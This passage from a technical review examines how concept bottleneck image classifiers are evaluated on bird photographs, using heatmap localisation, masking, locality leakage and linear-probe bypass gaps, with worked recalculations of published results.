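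CUB's 15 keypoints cover 12 kinds of body part once left and right are merged. Aysel and colleagues matched 89 of the 112 concepts to one of these parts and left out the other 23, which describe traits such as overall size and main colour. They set the smallest region to one-twelfth of the image, a rough area for each of the 12 parts. This is generous for a beak but may be strict for a large wing, because a region entirely on the wing can still exclude the wing's centre.

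The printed maps locate concepts poorly. For a white-breasted nuthatch, the map for "grey leg" covers the whole body, and one map for "blue crown" highlights an area around the leg. The table gives the average scores with concepts ranked by weight × score. The last column gives the chance that a region placed without regard to the bird contains a given point, which is calculated here and not a result from the paper.

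| Share of image in region | Top concept | Top three | Top five | Uniform chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 13.3% | 13.5% | 12.9% | 8.3% |
| 1/4 | 33.4% | 32.2% | 31.8% | 25.0% |
| 1/2 | 59.0% | 55.0% | 53.9% | 50.0% |

The scores are above uniform chance for every region size, but not by much. For the top concept, the score is 1.6 times chance for the smallest region and 1.2 times chance for the largest. Ranking the concepts by weight or by score alone made little difference in most cases.

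Uniform chance is also too easy to beat as a baseline, because photographers tend to put the bird near the middle. If the body parts were spread evenly over the middle 80 per cent of the photograph's width and height, a square at the centre of every image would contain 13 per cent of the part centres when it covered one-twelfth of the image, 39 per cent when it covered a quarter and 78 per cent when it covered half. The post-hoc CBM's maps would do no better than this fixed square at the smallest size and clearly worse at the other two. The 80 per cent spread is an assumption, but an evaluator could compute the real figure from the keypoints without running any model.

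These location results are stronger evidence against the model's explanations than the existence results, since they don't depend on concept labels. One of their two weaknesses is that the formula includes absent concepts, while Aysel and colleagues conclude that the maps for important concepts fail to align with the expected regions when those concepts are present. The formula can include an absent concept such as "white throat" because a bird's throat has a keypoint whatever its colour.

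The metric also uses the wrong cells when a concept is absent and its score is negative. If the concept is a white throat, the cells that lower the score should lie over the throat, where the map has its most negative values. But the metric uses the cells with the highest values, which may be anywhere else on the bird, so a model could use the throat correctly and still fail. Using the cells whose values have the same sign as the score would avoid this, provided that the score had a meaningful zero.

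### Sanity checks for one kind of model

Aysel and colleagues present the three metrics as sanity checks on whether a model identifies its concepts correctly, and say that the metrics do not directly measure how useful the concepts are as an explanation. They think existence and location are worth checking because a model can predict a concept from related features. Animals with hooves tend to be four-legged grazers, so a network can infer "hooves" from the rest of the animal, but telling a user that hooves were decisive helps little if the hooves are not visible.

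They also acknowledge limits to the location test. They had to make a best guess at which body part matches each concept, and they consider it debatable whether maps made from the features before averaging show where a concept is. A post-hoc CBM lacks a constraint used in their earlier model, which tied each feature map to one concept during training and so kept the locations of different concepts from mixing.

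Aysel and colleagues note that post-hoc CBMs were designed to use few resources, and they expect that an original CBM trained on annotations of individual images would "surely" do better on their benchmark, though they did not test one. This may not hold for location, because the original CBM had a lower concept trustworthiness score than the post-hoc CBM in tests by Huang and colleagues. Those tests used different networks and crops, and a different rule for what counts as a hit.

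The thesis calls the three scores "measures" instead of metrics and lists the paper as under review at *Image and Vision Computing* in July 2025. Two months later, Nguyen and colleagues described the scores as a more standardised set of metrics and restated their formulas, but did not measure them on other models. Aysel recommends CUB as the common benchmark for such comparisons. Few other datasets label both the concepts in each image and the positions of body parts, and Aysel and colleagues warn that researchers who rely on so few datasets may end up fitting their models to them.

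## Removing the evidence: masking and perturbation tests

If a "curved beak" score depends on the beak, hiding the beak should lower the score and hiding the tail should not. In a masking test, the evaluator covers one part of the photograph, runs the concept predictor again and records how much the score changes. The test doesn't need a heatmap, so it works on any concept predictor, but someone has to mark where each part is.

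### Control masks and the contrast

A black patch anywhere on a bird can disturb a network, so a fall in the score is not enough by itself. The evaluator also hides a control region and subtracts its effect:

contrast = fall with the concept's own part hidden − fall with a control region hidden

Suppose four invented models all give "red wing" a score of 0.90 on the same photograph:

| Model | Score, wing hidden | Score, head hidden | Contrast |
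|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 |
| Q | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05 |
| R | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.05 − 0.60 = −0.55 |
| S | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01 |

Model P depends on the wing. Model Q reacts to any patch, and without the control it would look as well grounded as P. Model R predicts the wing's colour from the head. Model S hardly reacts to either mask, so its evidence lies elsewhere or in several places.

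A randomly placed control mask often lands on the background, where it has little effect, so a control mask on another body part is a stricter test. Saralajew and colleagues use both in their audit. The masks should also be similar in size, since a patch over a wing hides more of the bird than one over a beak.

### Three measures of locality

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) proposes three measures of whether a concept predictor uses only relevant features. It defines the local region Lⱼ of concept j as the smallest set of pixels that fully determines the concept's value. For "red tail", this is the tail. If a concept depends on the whole image, every pixel is relevant, so any predictor passes. Below, g(x)ⱼ is the score for concept j on image x.

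Locality leakage is the furthest that the score can move when only the pixels outside the region change:

locality leakage = average over concepts j of the largest |g(x′)ⱼ − g(x)ⱼ|, where x′ equals x inside Lⱼ

To find x′, a program repeatedly adjusts the outside pixels in the direction that moves the score most. A value near 1 means that changing these pixels alone can turn a confident "present" into a confident "absent". Despite its name, the measure does not capture information about the label.

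Locality intervention swaps the image for a real one, x*, in which concept j has the same value and other concepts differ:

locality intervention = largest |g(x*)ⱼ − g(x)ⱼ| over real images x* with the same value of concept j

Raman and colleagues then take the maximum over concepts. Two red-winged birds with different heads should get the same "red wing" score. Using natural images is an advantage, but the images also differ in pose, lighting and the exact look of the wing, so a difference in scores may not come from the heads.

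Locality masking consists of two averages:

relevant masking = average of |g(x with Lⱼ hidden)ⱼ − g(x)ⱼ|

irrelevant masking = average of |g(x with another concept's region hidden)ⱼ − g(x)ⱼ|

A grounded model should have a high value for relevant masking and a low one for irrelevant masking. Both formulas measure only the size of the change, so a rise in the score counts as much as a fall.

### Squares and triangles

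The synthetic images of Raman and colleagues contain one, two, four or eight objects, each a square or a triangle in a fixed position. Every position has two concepts, "is square" and "is triangle". The shapes are independent of each other, so a model gains nothing by looking at the wrong position. All the models in the table had perfect accuracy:

| Model | Locality leakage | Relevant masking | Irrelevant masking |
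|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CBM, seven layers | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.724 | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.635 | 0.384 | 0.329 |

Raman and colleagues emphasise the leakage column, in which the plain CBM is the worst of the three. In both masking columns, however, it does best. Consider an ideal predictor that outputs exact zeros and ones and uses only the right position. With the object hidden it has no evidence, so it gives every image the same score m. If a share p of the images have the concept, its average change is

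p(1 − m) + (1 − p)m

This equals 0.5 for any m when squares and triangles are equally common. The plain CBM therefore responds to masking the relevant object exactly as the ideal predictor would, and it responds little to masking the irrelevant one. The other two models respond almost as much to masking the irrelevant object as to masking the relevant one.

The two measures give different results because they test different things. Locality leakage shows that some pattern of outside pixels can change the score, even if no natural image contains such a pattern. Masking comes closer to showing what the model relies on in ordinary use. Neural networks are generally vulnerable to adversarial attacks, in which small engineered changes fool the network, and the locality leakage test resembles such an attack. Raman and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance but find the result surprising on such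 a simple dataset, where nothing in the training images should lead the model to use outside pixels.

Deeper convolutional concept predictors had higher locality leakage, which was at least 0.4 in every model and above 0.9 in those with seven layers. Raman and colleagues attribute the increase to depth itself, since it persisted when they held the number of parameters or the size of the visible patch constant. In fully connected networks, however, extra layers generally lowered leakage. Neither penalising large weights nor training on adversarial images brought leakage below 0.6 without reducing accuracy.

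They also computed the impurity scores of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues for convolutional models of different depths. The oracle score stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 and the niche score between 0.41 and 0.47, although locality leakage varied widely. This experiment supports the point that scores computed from concept values alone can't be used to tell which pixels produced those values.

### Masking birds and everyday scenes

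Raman and colleagues used only masking to compare model types on photographs, because the changes used to measure locality leakage distort images too much. On CUB, the mask is a black circle around the part's centre with a radius of 30 per cent of the image's width, but it leaves pixels closer to another part uncovered. Their other dataset, COCO, contains everyday scenes. The concepts there are ten kinds of object, such as forks or broccoli, and the mask fills the object's annotated box.

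| Dataset | Model | Relevant masking | Irrelevant masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Plain CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB | Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB | Probabilistic CBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO | Plain CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | Concept embedding model | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO | Probabilistic CBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |

For the concept embedding model and the probabilistic CBM on CUB, scores change by at most 0.035 on average, whichever part the mask covers. Saralajew and colleagues cite this result as a change in concept accuracy of at most 3.5 points, and Raman and colleagues also describe a loss in accuracy. But the formula measures the change in score, not in accuracy. With a threshold of 0.5, a score can fall from 0.95 to 0.55 without affecting accuracy, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the decision.

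With p at 0.10, roughly the share of "present" labels in CUB, the ideal predictor's average change is at least 0.10, which it reaches by treating every hidden part as lacking the concept. The plain CBM's 0.113 for relevant masking is therefore not too low, since a score near zero can't fall much. However, hiding an unrelated part has nearly the same effect, which is evidence against this model. The concept embedding model and the probabilistic CBM stay well below 0.10 even when the right part is hidden, so most of what they use must still be visible. Less confident scores would lower the ideal predictor's minimum somewhat, but hardly to 0.008.

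These results are in tension with the paper's advice to prefer models with richer representations, such as these two. Raman and colleagues note that the probabilistic CBM has a wider gap than the plain CBM between relevant and irrelevant masking on COCO. Its ratio is larger (3 against 1.5), but its difference is smaller (0.016 against 0.049). On CUB, the difference is 0.001 for both recommended models and 0.006 for the plain CBM. The recommended models' scores are steadier, but there is no sign that they are better grounded.

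### Deleting the concept's region in label-free models

Jeon and colleagues included a deletion test in their study of the locality-aware CBM. For each concept that GPT-4o judged to be present, they set the pixels inside the annotated box to zero and compared the concept's score before and after. They first converted the scores to values between 0 and 1. On CUB, the standard label-free CBM kept 87.2 per cent of a concept's score and VLG-CBM kept 90.4 per cent. The locality-aware model kept 79.3 per cent. The table gives the average fall in the score:

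| Dataset | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM | Locality-aware CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.177 |
| ImageNet animals | 0.059 | 0.013 | 0.098 |
| Stanford Cars | 0.037 | 0.073 | 0.156 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin) | 0.164 | 0.104 | 0.273 |

The percentages make the models look less responsive than they are, because the squashing function maps a raw score of zero to 0.5. A concept whose evidence disappeared completely might therefore still keep more than half its score. On CUB, the label-free CBM's score fell by 0.110 and kept 87.2 per cent of its original value, so it started at about 0.86. If a raw score of zero means no evidence either way, the largest fall to expect is 0.36, and the model lost about three-tenths of that. By the same calculation, the locality-aware model lost about half and VLG-CBM about a fifth. The order of the models is unchanged, but keeping 87 per cent of the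 score does not mean that a model almost ignores the region.

Jeon and colleagues do not describe a control mask. The locality-aware model has the largest fall on all four datasets, which fits their claim that it attends more to the right region. The result would also fit a model that reacts more strongly to any black rectangle, like model Q in the invented example. Blacking out a second box of the same size elsewhere on the object would distinguish between the two explanations.

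The same limit applies to an example that Huang and colleagues gave when they introduced the concept trustworthiness score. An original CBM assigned "grey forehead" a probability of 86.4 per cent on one photograph, and still assigned it 82.7 per cent after they removed the bird's head, including the forehead. The Grad-CAM map for the concept was centred on the underside of the bird. The result is striking, but it comes from only one photograph, and an example chosen for a paper's opening page is unlikely to be typical.

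### Unfamiliar images

A common objection to masking is that the training images included no birds with blacked-out patches. The network's score may therefore change because the masked image is unfamiliar rather than because evidence is missing.

Control masks address part of this objection, since a patch over the head looks about as strange as one over the wing. As another check, Raman and colleagues repeated the CUB test using the average pixel value from the training images as the fill instead of black, and found the same pattern. With either fill, hiding the belly affected belly concepts no more than unrelated ones, such as those of the back and forehead.

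The objection is also weaker when a score doesn't change. The strangeness of an altered image could explain why a score moves without good reason, but it doesn't explain well why a "tail colour" score stays the same after the tail is removed. The objection applies most strongly to locality leakage, where the program may change the pixels outside the concept's region without limit. Raman and colleagues responded by adding a penalty for distance from the original image. They could still find images with small changes and locality leakage near 1, although ordinary adversarial examples would be expected to give the same result.

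In 2019, Hooker and colleagues introduced a more thorough remedy, remove-and-retrain, for evaluating heatmaps. The evaluator deletes the pixels that a heatmap marks as important from every image in the dataset, trains a new model on the result and measures the loss of accuracy. Because the new model is trained on images with deleted pixels, such images are not unfamiliar to it. But as *GANMEX* (2020) points out, the procedure measures a series of retrained models instead of the original one. This is a serious drawback for a concept bottleneck model, because a network retrained on bird images with the wings deleted could learn to infer wing colour from the species, and its success would not show which parts of the image the original model used.

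Masks can also reveal what they are meant to hide. A black patch cut to the outline of a long beak still shows that the beak is long. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) reports that Rong and colleagues found this problem, which they call class information leakage, in masks filled with a single fixed value. They instead fill the gap by interpolating from the surrounding pixels and adding noise, which makes the mask harder to detect. The circles used by Raman and colleagues and the boxes used by Jeon and colleagues reveal less about a part's shape than a mask cut to its outline would, though a box's proportions still hint at it.

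### When another part is fair evidence

If a branch hides a bird's tail, a birdwatcher who sees the white chest of a familiar species will still say that the tail is white, and will usually be right. It seems harsh to fault a model for making the same inference.

Raman and colleagues accept that some such inferences are necessary. They tested tail colour and tail shape with masks of increasing size, looking only at predictions made with at least 75 per cent confidence. Larger masks changed the scores more, but even the largest did not bring them near 50 per cent, which would indicate uncertainty. The researchers suggest that the model infers the tail's colour from features such as the chest, and that it may have learned to do so because some training photographs hide the tail. Class-level labels encourage this because they include parts that are hidden in the photograph.

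They also prove that such inferences can be very accurate. Suppose a model already knows some concepts perfectly and has s rules of the form "if the chest is white, the tail is white". Each rule is right at least 1 − α of the time when it applies, and each applies to at least a share β of the images. The model goes through the rules in order, uses the first that applies and otherwise guesses "absent". Its error is then at most

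α + (1 − β)ˢ

With ten rules that each apply to half the images and are right 95 per cent of the time, the bound is 0.05 + 0.001, or about 5 per cent, even though the model never uses the tail. The proof multiplies probabilities as if the rules applied independently, which is unrealistic for the attributes of a bird, so the 5 per cent is only illustrative. Whatever the exact figure, strong correlations make it possible to predict a concept well from the wrong evidence.

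The definition of a local region has the same problem. If the head is enough to identify the species, it also determines every class-level label, including the tail's. Taken literally, "the smallest set of pixels that fully determines the value" could then be the head. Raman and colleagues avoid this in practice by using the annotated position of each part, so in effect they decide in advance that "red tail" should mean a visible tail.

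Whether that decision is right depends on the purpose of the explanation. A tail score inferred from the chest is a reasonable guess about the bird, but a user who takes it for an observation of the tail will treat it as separate evidence, even though it only repeats information from the chest. A practical compromise is to test only on photographs in which the part is clearly visible, because the concept can then be predicted from the part itself.

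More varied training data should reduce this behaviour. When Raman and colleagues trained on a larger share of a dataset's combinations of concept values, locality intervention fell. With half of the combinations, it was 0.06 on the eight-object images and 0.14 on CUB and COCO. This remedy is limited on CUB because concepts are labelled by class, so the 200 species can supply at most 200 combinations of the 112 concepts.

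### When accuracy hides the effect

Some masking studies report changes in accuracy instead of changes in scores, and a small drop in accuracy can be misleading. Huang and colleagues, who introduced the concept integrity score, ran the reverse test by hiding the background and leaving the bird. For their model with grouped filters, concept accuracy on CUB fell by 5.45 per cent and task accuracy by 41.5 per cent, in a single training run. Correct "absent" predictions can keep concept accuracy high while the few scores that identify the species go wrong. The label predictor also responds to changes in a score that are too small to cross the threshold, which concept accuracy doesn't measure. Recording only concept accuracy would therefore have made the background seem almost irrelevant.

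### Removal compared with heatmaps

A heatmap covers the whole image, so it can reveal evidence in a place that nobody thought to check, such as the underside of the bird in the "grey forehead" example. A masking test covers only the regions that the evaluator chose, but it measures the model's response to a changed input and doesn't depend on a particular way of attributing the score to pixels. The two work well in sequence, because hiding the underside after a heatmap has highlighted it would test whether the heatmap was right.

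Deleting image regions and comparing heatmaps with annotations can rank models differently. On Stanford Cars, VLG-CBM's heatmaps overlapped the annotated parts less than the standard label-free CBM's did, but its scores fell about twice as far when Jeon and colleagues deleted those parts. On the skin images, the standard model's hot regions contained the annotated point slightly more often than the locality-aware model's, but the standard model's scores fell less after deletion.

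Redundant evidence can cause such disagreements. Suppose the logit for "red wing" is 5 from the wing plus 5 from the head minus 2:

| Hidden | Logit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 0.9997 |
| Wing | 3 | 0.95 |
| Head | 3 | 0.95 |
| Wing and head | −2 | 0.12 |

A Grad-CAM map of the logit could correctly show the wing and the head as equally important. When the parts are masked one at a time, the score falls by 0.05 for each and the contrast is zero, as if the model used neither. A small fall therefore shows only that the part was not necessary for the score, not that the model did not use it. Recording logits as well as scores, and masking the parts together as well as separately, would reveal that the model uses both.

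## Several tests applied to the same models: the 2026 audit of CUB

Most papers apply their own test to their own models, so when two tests disagree, the cause may be the models rather than the tests. In October 2026, Saralajew and colleagues reduced this problem by running probes, a localisation test and an occlusion test on a small family of models trained on CUB. They wanted to know where these models' accuracy comes from, because a classifier given the crowdworkers' concept annotations predicts the species correctly only 37.5 per cent of the time.

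Three models appear in most of the comparisons:

- **The CBM** is a jointly trained model built on the ResNet-18 network.
- **The concept embedding model** uses the same network and represents each concept by a vector of 16 numbers.
- **The constrained model** is a CBM whose image features each depend on a patch of 33 × 33 pixels, in a crop 224 pixels wide. It computes a separate feature vector for every concept and learns from concept labels alone, so a probe has to predict the species from its scores.

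Saralajew and colleagues trained each model three times on class-level labels and three times on instance-level labels. The probe and concept results below are averages over those runs.

### Bypass, encoding and embedding gaps

The label predictor of a concept embedding model receives vectors, while the user reads only the concept scores. To measure how much this matters, Saralajew and colleagues froze each model and trained linear probes to predict the species from different outputs. They then calculated three differences in species accuracy:

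bypass gap = model's own accuracy − accuracy of a probe on the concept scores

encoding gap = accuracy of a probe on the concept scores − accuracy of a probe on the rounded scores

embedding gap = accuracy of a probe on the vectors − accuracy of a probe on the concept scores

A large bypass gap means that a linear probe can't extract enough information from the concept scores to account for the model's accuracy. The encoding gap measures how much species information is lost when each exact score is reduced to "present" or "absent". The embedding gap measures what the vectors contain beyond the scores.

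| Labels | Model | Own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores | Bypass gap | Encoding gap | Embedding gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-level | CBM | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | 3.6 | 0.6 | – |
| Class-level | Concept embedding model | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 7.2 | 0.1 | 5.3 |
| Instance-level | CBM | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | 1.0 | 5.1 | – |
| Instance-level | Concept embedding model | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 15.3 | 13.5 | 16.3 |

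The concept embedding model has the larger bypass gap with both kinds of label. Switching from class-level to instance-level labels lowered the species accuracy recoverable from its concept scores by more than 17 points, but the model's own species accuracy fell by only nine because its concept vectors made up for much of the loss. Parisini and colleagues describe this kind of leakage in concept embedding models as "present by design".

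The CBM's gap of 3.6 points needs a different explanation, because the label predictor of an ordinary CBM receives only the concept scores. Saralajew and colleagues first interpret the gap as a sign that the model depends somewhat on other pathways. They then caution that the model's label predictor was trained together with the rest of the network, whereas the probe was trained afterwards on frozen scores. This difference in training is the more plausible explanation for this architecture, so a few points of any bypass gap may come from how the gap is measured. That matters for the concept embedding model's gap of 7.2 points with class-level labels, but much less for its gap of 15.3 points with instance-level labels.

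The embedding gap avoids this problem because it compares one probe with another. The gap is 5.3 points with class-level labels and 16.3 with instance-level labels, so the conclusion about the concept embedding model still holds. In both cases, the probe on the vectors also came within two points of the model's own accuracy, which suggests that linear probes are strong enough for this purpose. However, that probe had 1,792 input values (112 vectors of 16 numbers), while the probe on the concept scores had only 112.

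A small bypass gap doesn't prove that a model uses its scores, because the vectors and the scores could both identify the species while the label predictor relies on the vectors alone. Saralajew and colleagues therefore also checked individual predictions. They rounded the 112 scores for each photograph and found the species whose class-level labels differed from them on the fewest concepts. For the concept embedding model, the closest species differed on about four of the 112 concepts on average. It was the true species for 70.5 per cent of the photographs. It was the species the model predicted for 79.5 per cent, so in about a fifth of cases the displayed concepts fitted another species better than the predicted one.

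### Shrinking the visible patch

The CBM predicts species only from its concept scores, yet with instance-level labels its accuracy is 58.2 per cent, about 20 points above the reference from the annotations. Rounding the scores to "present" or "absent" removes only a quarter of that excess, so most of the extra species information must lie in the pattern of the concept predictor's present and absent answers.

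Saralajew and colleagues built a series of models from one template. For each concept, the network computes a feature vector at every position in the image and measures its cosine similarity to a learned vector for that concept. The highest similarity is the concept score. A linear probe then predicts the species from the 112 scores. Because the prediction depends only on these scores, any change in its accuracy reflects a change in the information they contain.

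They varied the patch size by replacing ResNet-50, whose features can draw on the whole bird, with versions of BagNet, a network that limits every feature to a small square. All the models in the table learned from class-level labels:

| Network | Feature vectors | Training | Concept accuracy | Concept AUC | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Separate | Concepts only | 95.8% | 92.9% | 72.1% |
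| BagNet, 33 pixels | Separate | Concepts only | 90.4% | 83.2% | 42.8% |
| BagNet, 17 pixels | Separate | Concepts only | 84.0% | 80.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet, 9 pixels | Separate | Concepts only | 76.2% | 74.0% | 15.9% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | Separate | Joint | 70.6% | 72.4% | 55.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Shared | Concepts only | 82.5% | 84.0% | 64.7% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | Shared | Concepts only | 77.2% | 70.5% | 20.6% |

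Replacing ResNet-50 with a model limited to 33-pixel patches lowers species accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only about five. Saralajew and colleagues infer that most of the species information in the ResNet-50 scores comes from context beyond a local patch. The ResNet-50 model learned its concepts without species labels, but because the concept labels are assigned per class, a predictor can still improve its concept accuracy by recognising the species.

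Some of the accuracy may have been lost because small patches exclude legitimate evidence. A 33-pixel patch covers about a seventh of the width of the crop, which is too little to judge the shape of a wing or a pattern that runs across the back. A model that reads such concepts from the right place would therefore also get worse as its patches shrink. Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge that very small patches miss this evidence, and that switching networks may change more than the patch size. The fall from 72 to 43 per cent is therefore better read as an upper estimate of how much non-local species cues contribute in this comparison.

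They also point out that the constrained model's accuracy lies in the reference band around 37.5 per cent. Its accuracy is 43 per cent with class-level labels and 25 per cent with instance-level labels. A band wide enough to include both figures is a weak test, particularly as it has no stated limits.

### Joint training, shared vectors and the length of a vector

Adding the species loss to the 33-pixel model lowered its concept accuracy from 90.4 to 70.6 per cent but increased the species accuracy recoverable from its scores, which rose from 43 to 55 per cent. Smaller patches had lowered both figures, so neither can be used as a substitute for the other. AUC fell by 11 points and concept accuracy by 20, so part of the fall in accuracy may come from scores that crossed the threshold without changing their order. The result also depends on the weight given to concept errors in joint training,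 which Saralajew and colleagues tried with only one patch size.

Sharing feature vectors between concepts lowered species accuracy by seven points for ResNet-50 and 22 for the 33-pixel network. The opposite might be expected, since Saralajew and colleagues list sharing among the routes by which species information can enter concept scores, because every concept then draws on the same features. They attribute the drop to scoring by cosine similarity, under which one vector can match both "yellow wing" and "striped wing" only if the learned vectors for those two concepts are nearly the same. Concepts that occur in the same patch therefore compete. The template thus needs separate vectors, but this leaves open whether sharing adds species information in an ordinary CBM, which doesn't use cosine similarity.

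The same geometry complicates a further experiment on an ordinary CBM, whose concept scores depend on the lengths of vectors as well as their directions:

score = ‖image features‖ × ‖concept weights‖ × cosine of the angle between them

The two lengths together accounted for 99.7 per cent of the variation in the scores. When Saralajew and colleagues fixed both lengths at 1, concept accuracy fell only from 82.8 to 81.6 per cent, while task accuracy fell from 39.8 to 3.4 per cent. They conclude that length carries species information, but fixing the lengths also makes the concepts compete for a direction, because this CBM uses one shared vector for all of them. The ResNet-50 model with separate vectors also ignores length, and its scores still identify the species 72 per cent of the time. Length may carry some species information, but high accuracy doesn't require it.

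### How the head becomes a proxy

Saralajew and colleagues located the evidence behind each score of the constrained model by taking the patch with the highest similarity, then measured the distance from its centre to the annotated body part. They tested only cases where the concept was present, the crowdworker was fairly sure of the answer, the part was visible and the model predicted the concept. Around 68,000 image-concept pairs met these conditions for the model trained on class-level labels, and around 77,000 for the one trained on instance-level labels.

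A peak must be less than 34 pixels from a part to count as a hit. A circle of that radius covers about 7 per cent of the crop, so a randomly placed peak would hit a given part at most about 7 per cent of the time.

| Body part of the concept | Hits, class-level labels | Hits, instance-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
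| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the model usually locates head concepts on the head but rarely locates body, wing or tail concepts on the correct part. Saralajew and colleagues report that it predicts these other concepts mostly from the head. This bias arises because training rewards whichever patch best predicts a label, whether or not the patch shows the part that the label describes. If every photograph of a species is labelled "yellow wing", a patch of head can predict that label even when the wing is out of sight, because the head distinguishes species well and is visible in most photographs. The same patch is just as useful for predicting "white belly" or "forked tail".

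Instance-level labels weaken this shortcut because they vary within a species. If the crowdworker marks "yellow wing" only where a yellow wing is visible, the head predicts the label less reliably and the wing becomes more useful. The hit rate for head concepts fell from 80 to 59 per cent, but this isn't necessarily a loss. Some of the 80 per cent may reflect the bias towards the head, since a model that looked there for every concept would do very well on head concepts.

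The improvement is also smaller than it appears in the table. In a stricter test, Saralajew and colleagues compared concepts that share a description but belong to different parts, such as a yellow wing and a yellow belly, and counted how often the peak was closer to the right part. The model scored 51.9 per cent with class-level labels and 56.9 per cent with instance-level labels, against 50 per cent for chance. Tail and leg concepts stayed near or below the level of random placement, partly because these parts are small and lie at the edge of the bird.

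### Blurring the part

Localisation of this kind works only for models with local features. To include the concept embedding model, Saralajew and colleagues adapted the removal tests of Huang and colleagues and Jeon and colleagues. They blurred the body part that belongs to a concept and recorded the fall in its score, then repeated this with a randomly placed mask and with a mask over an unrelated part. Both models in this test learned from class-level labels. The falls for the two control masks follow from the published contrasts:

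| Model | Fall, own part blurred | Fall, random mask | Fall, unrelated part blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained model | 0.437 | 0.082 | 0.284 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.034 | 0.017 | 0.031 |

Scores run from −1 to 1 in the constrained model and from 0 to 1 in the concept embedding model, so they can only be compared within each row.

In the constrained model, blurring an unrelated part lowers the score about two-thirds as much as blurring the right part. A test using only random masks would miss this and make the model look well grounded, because blurring the right part lowers the score more than five times as much as blurring a random area. The average also hides a large difference between body parts. Scores for head concepts fell by 0.755 when the head was out of view, whereas scores for other concepts fell by only 0.135 when their own parts were. This difference fits the localisation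 results and is a second kind of evidence for the head-proxy explanation.

The concept embedding model's scores hardly changed under any mask. Raman and colleagues had found almost the same thing using black circles instead of blurring. The logits might have changed more, but what remained in the picture was enough to keep the scores nearly the same.

Blurring a concept's own part nevertheless changed the species that the concept embedding model predicted in 19.4 per cent of pairs. A user would see a new species next to nearly the same concept score. The bypass gap suggests that this probably happened because blurring changed the vectors, which the label predictor uses. Saralajew and colleagues give this figure only for masks on the concept's own part, so some of the changes may be a response to blurring in general. They also report label changes in 29.1 per cent of pairs for the constrained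 model, but that model's label predictor was never trained and performs at chance level. If the figure comes from that predictor, it is not evidence of how the model identifies species.

### Where the tests agree and where they clash

The probes and the occlusion test both show that the concept embedding model's concept scores do not fully account for its predictions. This cannot be seen from its concept accuracy. With class-level labels, the model gets 94.9 per cent of concepts right and has an AUC of 90.2 per cent, the best figures of the three main models.

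Rounding the scores does not reveal it either. The encoding gap is 0.1 points, so the exact scores contain almost no species information beyond the yes-or-no answers. An evaluator who looked for leakage only by comparing exact and rounded scores would pass this model. The species information is in the yes-or-no answers, which a predictor can get right by recognising the bird.

The test results conflict in a different way for the constrained model. Its bypass gap is zero by construction, because only a probe on its concept scores predicts the species, yet many of those scores come from the wrong part of the bird. Closing the bypass makes the label depend on the concept scores without ensuring that a wing score depends on the wing.

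Replacing class-level labels with instance-level ones improved the constrained model's localisation but lowered its concept accuracy from 90.4 to 74.8 per cent. In the concept embedding model, the same change doubled the bypass gap. The choice of labels therefore depends on whether a developer gives priority to concept accuracy or localisation.

Concept accuracy can't show which labels a model was trained on. Saralajew and colleagues scored the concept embedding model trained on class-level labels against the crowdworkers' answers. It matched 81.2 per cent of them, slightly more than the version trained on those answers. Copying each species' typical attributes would score as well, so the higher figure isn't evidence that the model's predictions depend more on what is in the photograph.

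Other comparisons on shared models have produced similar conflicts. Jeon and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether the concepts that contributed most to a decision were present in the image. VLG-CBM did better than the standard label-free CBM on this measure but had done worse on localisation. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* applies several metrics to models that learn their concepts from foundation models, and reports that concept accuracy and concept quality are not strongly correlated.

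### Changing one attribute of a bird

An experiment that alters the bird instead of hiding part of it independently supports the species-cue explanation. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to produce birds with one unusual attribute, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. The generator creates two related images at once, one of the blue jay and one of a bird that can plausibly have a yellow crown, and averages the similar parts of the two generation processes. This transfers the crown colour and keeps the rest of the jay. After automatic filtering and human checks, the set contained 38,400 images covering 768 combinations of species and attribute.

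A predictor that uses the crown region should report that the crown is yellow. In Bader and colleagues' example, the CBM still reports a blue crown, and it lists exactly the concepts of an ordinary blue jay. Across the dataset, CBMs could not reliably detect the substituted attributes, whether they were trained on class-level or instance-level labels. Instance-level labels improved the constrained model's localisation, but this result shows that better localisation does not guarantee that a model will detect an unexpected colour. Some of the errors may occur because generated pictures differ from photographs, but an unfamiliar picture would be more likely to produce a muddled list of concepts than the species' exact usual list.

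### One dataset, an incomplete grid and no interventions

Saralajew and colleagues tested only CUB, and warn against treating their figures as estimates for other datasets. The head-proxy result in particular depends on birds having distinctive heads and on every image of a species having the same concept labels. The same shortcut would help a model less on the knee X-rays, where each image has its own concept labels.

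The models also weren't all tested in the same way. Localisation was tested only on the constrained model, and the occlusion test omitted the ordinary CBM, so the audit doesn't show whether the CBM's scores respond to their evidence better than the concept embedding model's. The constrained model received images cropped around the bird, while the other two received photographs that could be stretched or missing part of the bird. The occlusion test used 69,228 pairs for the constrained model and 25,994 for the concept embedding model. The ablation didn't cover every combination of its settings, so it can't show exactly how much each possible source contributes to a standard CBM's accuracy.

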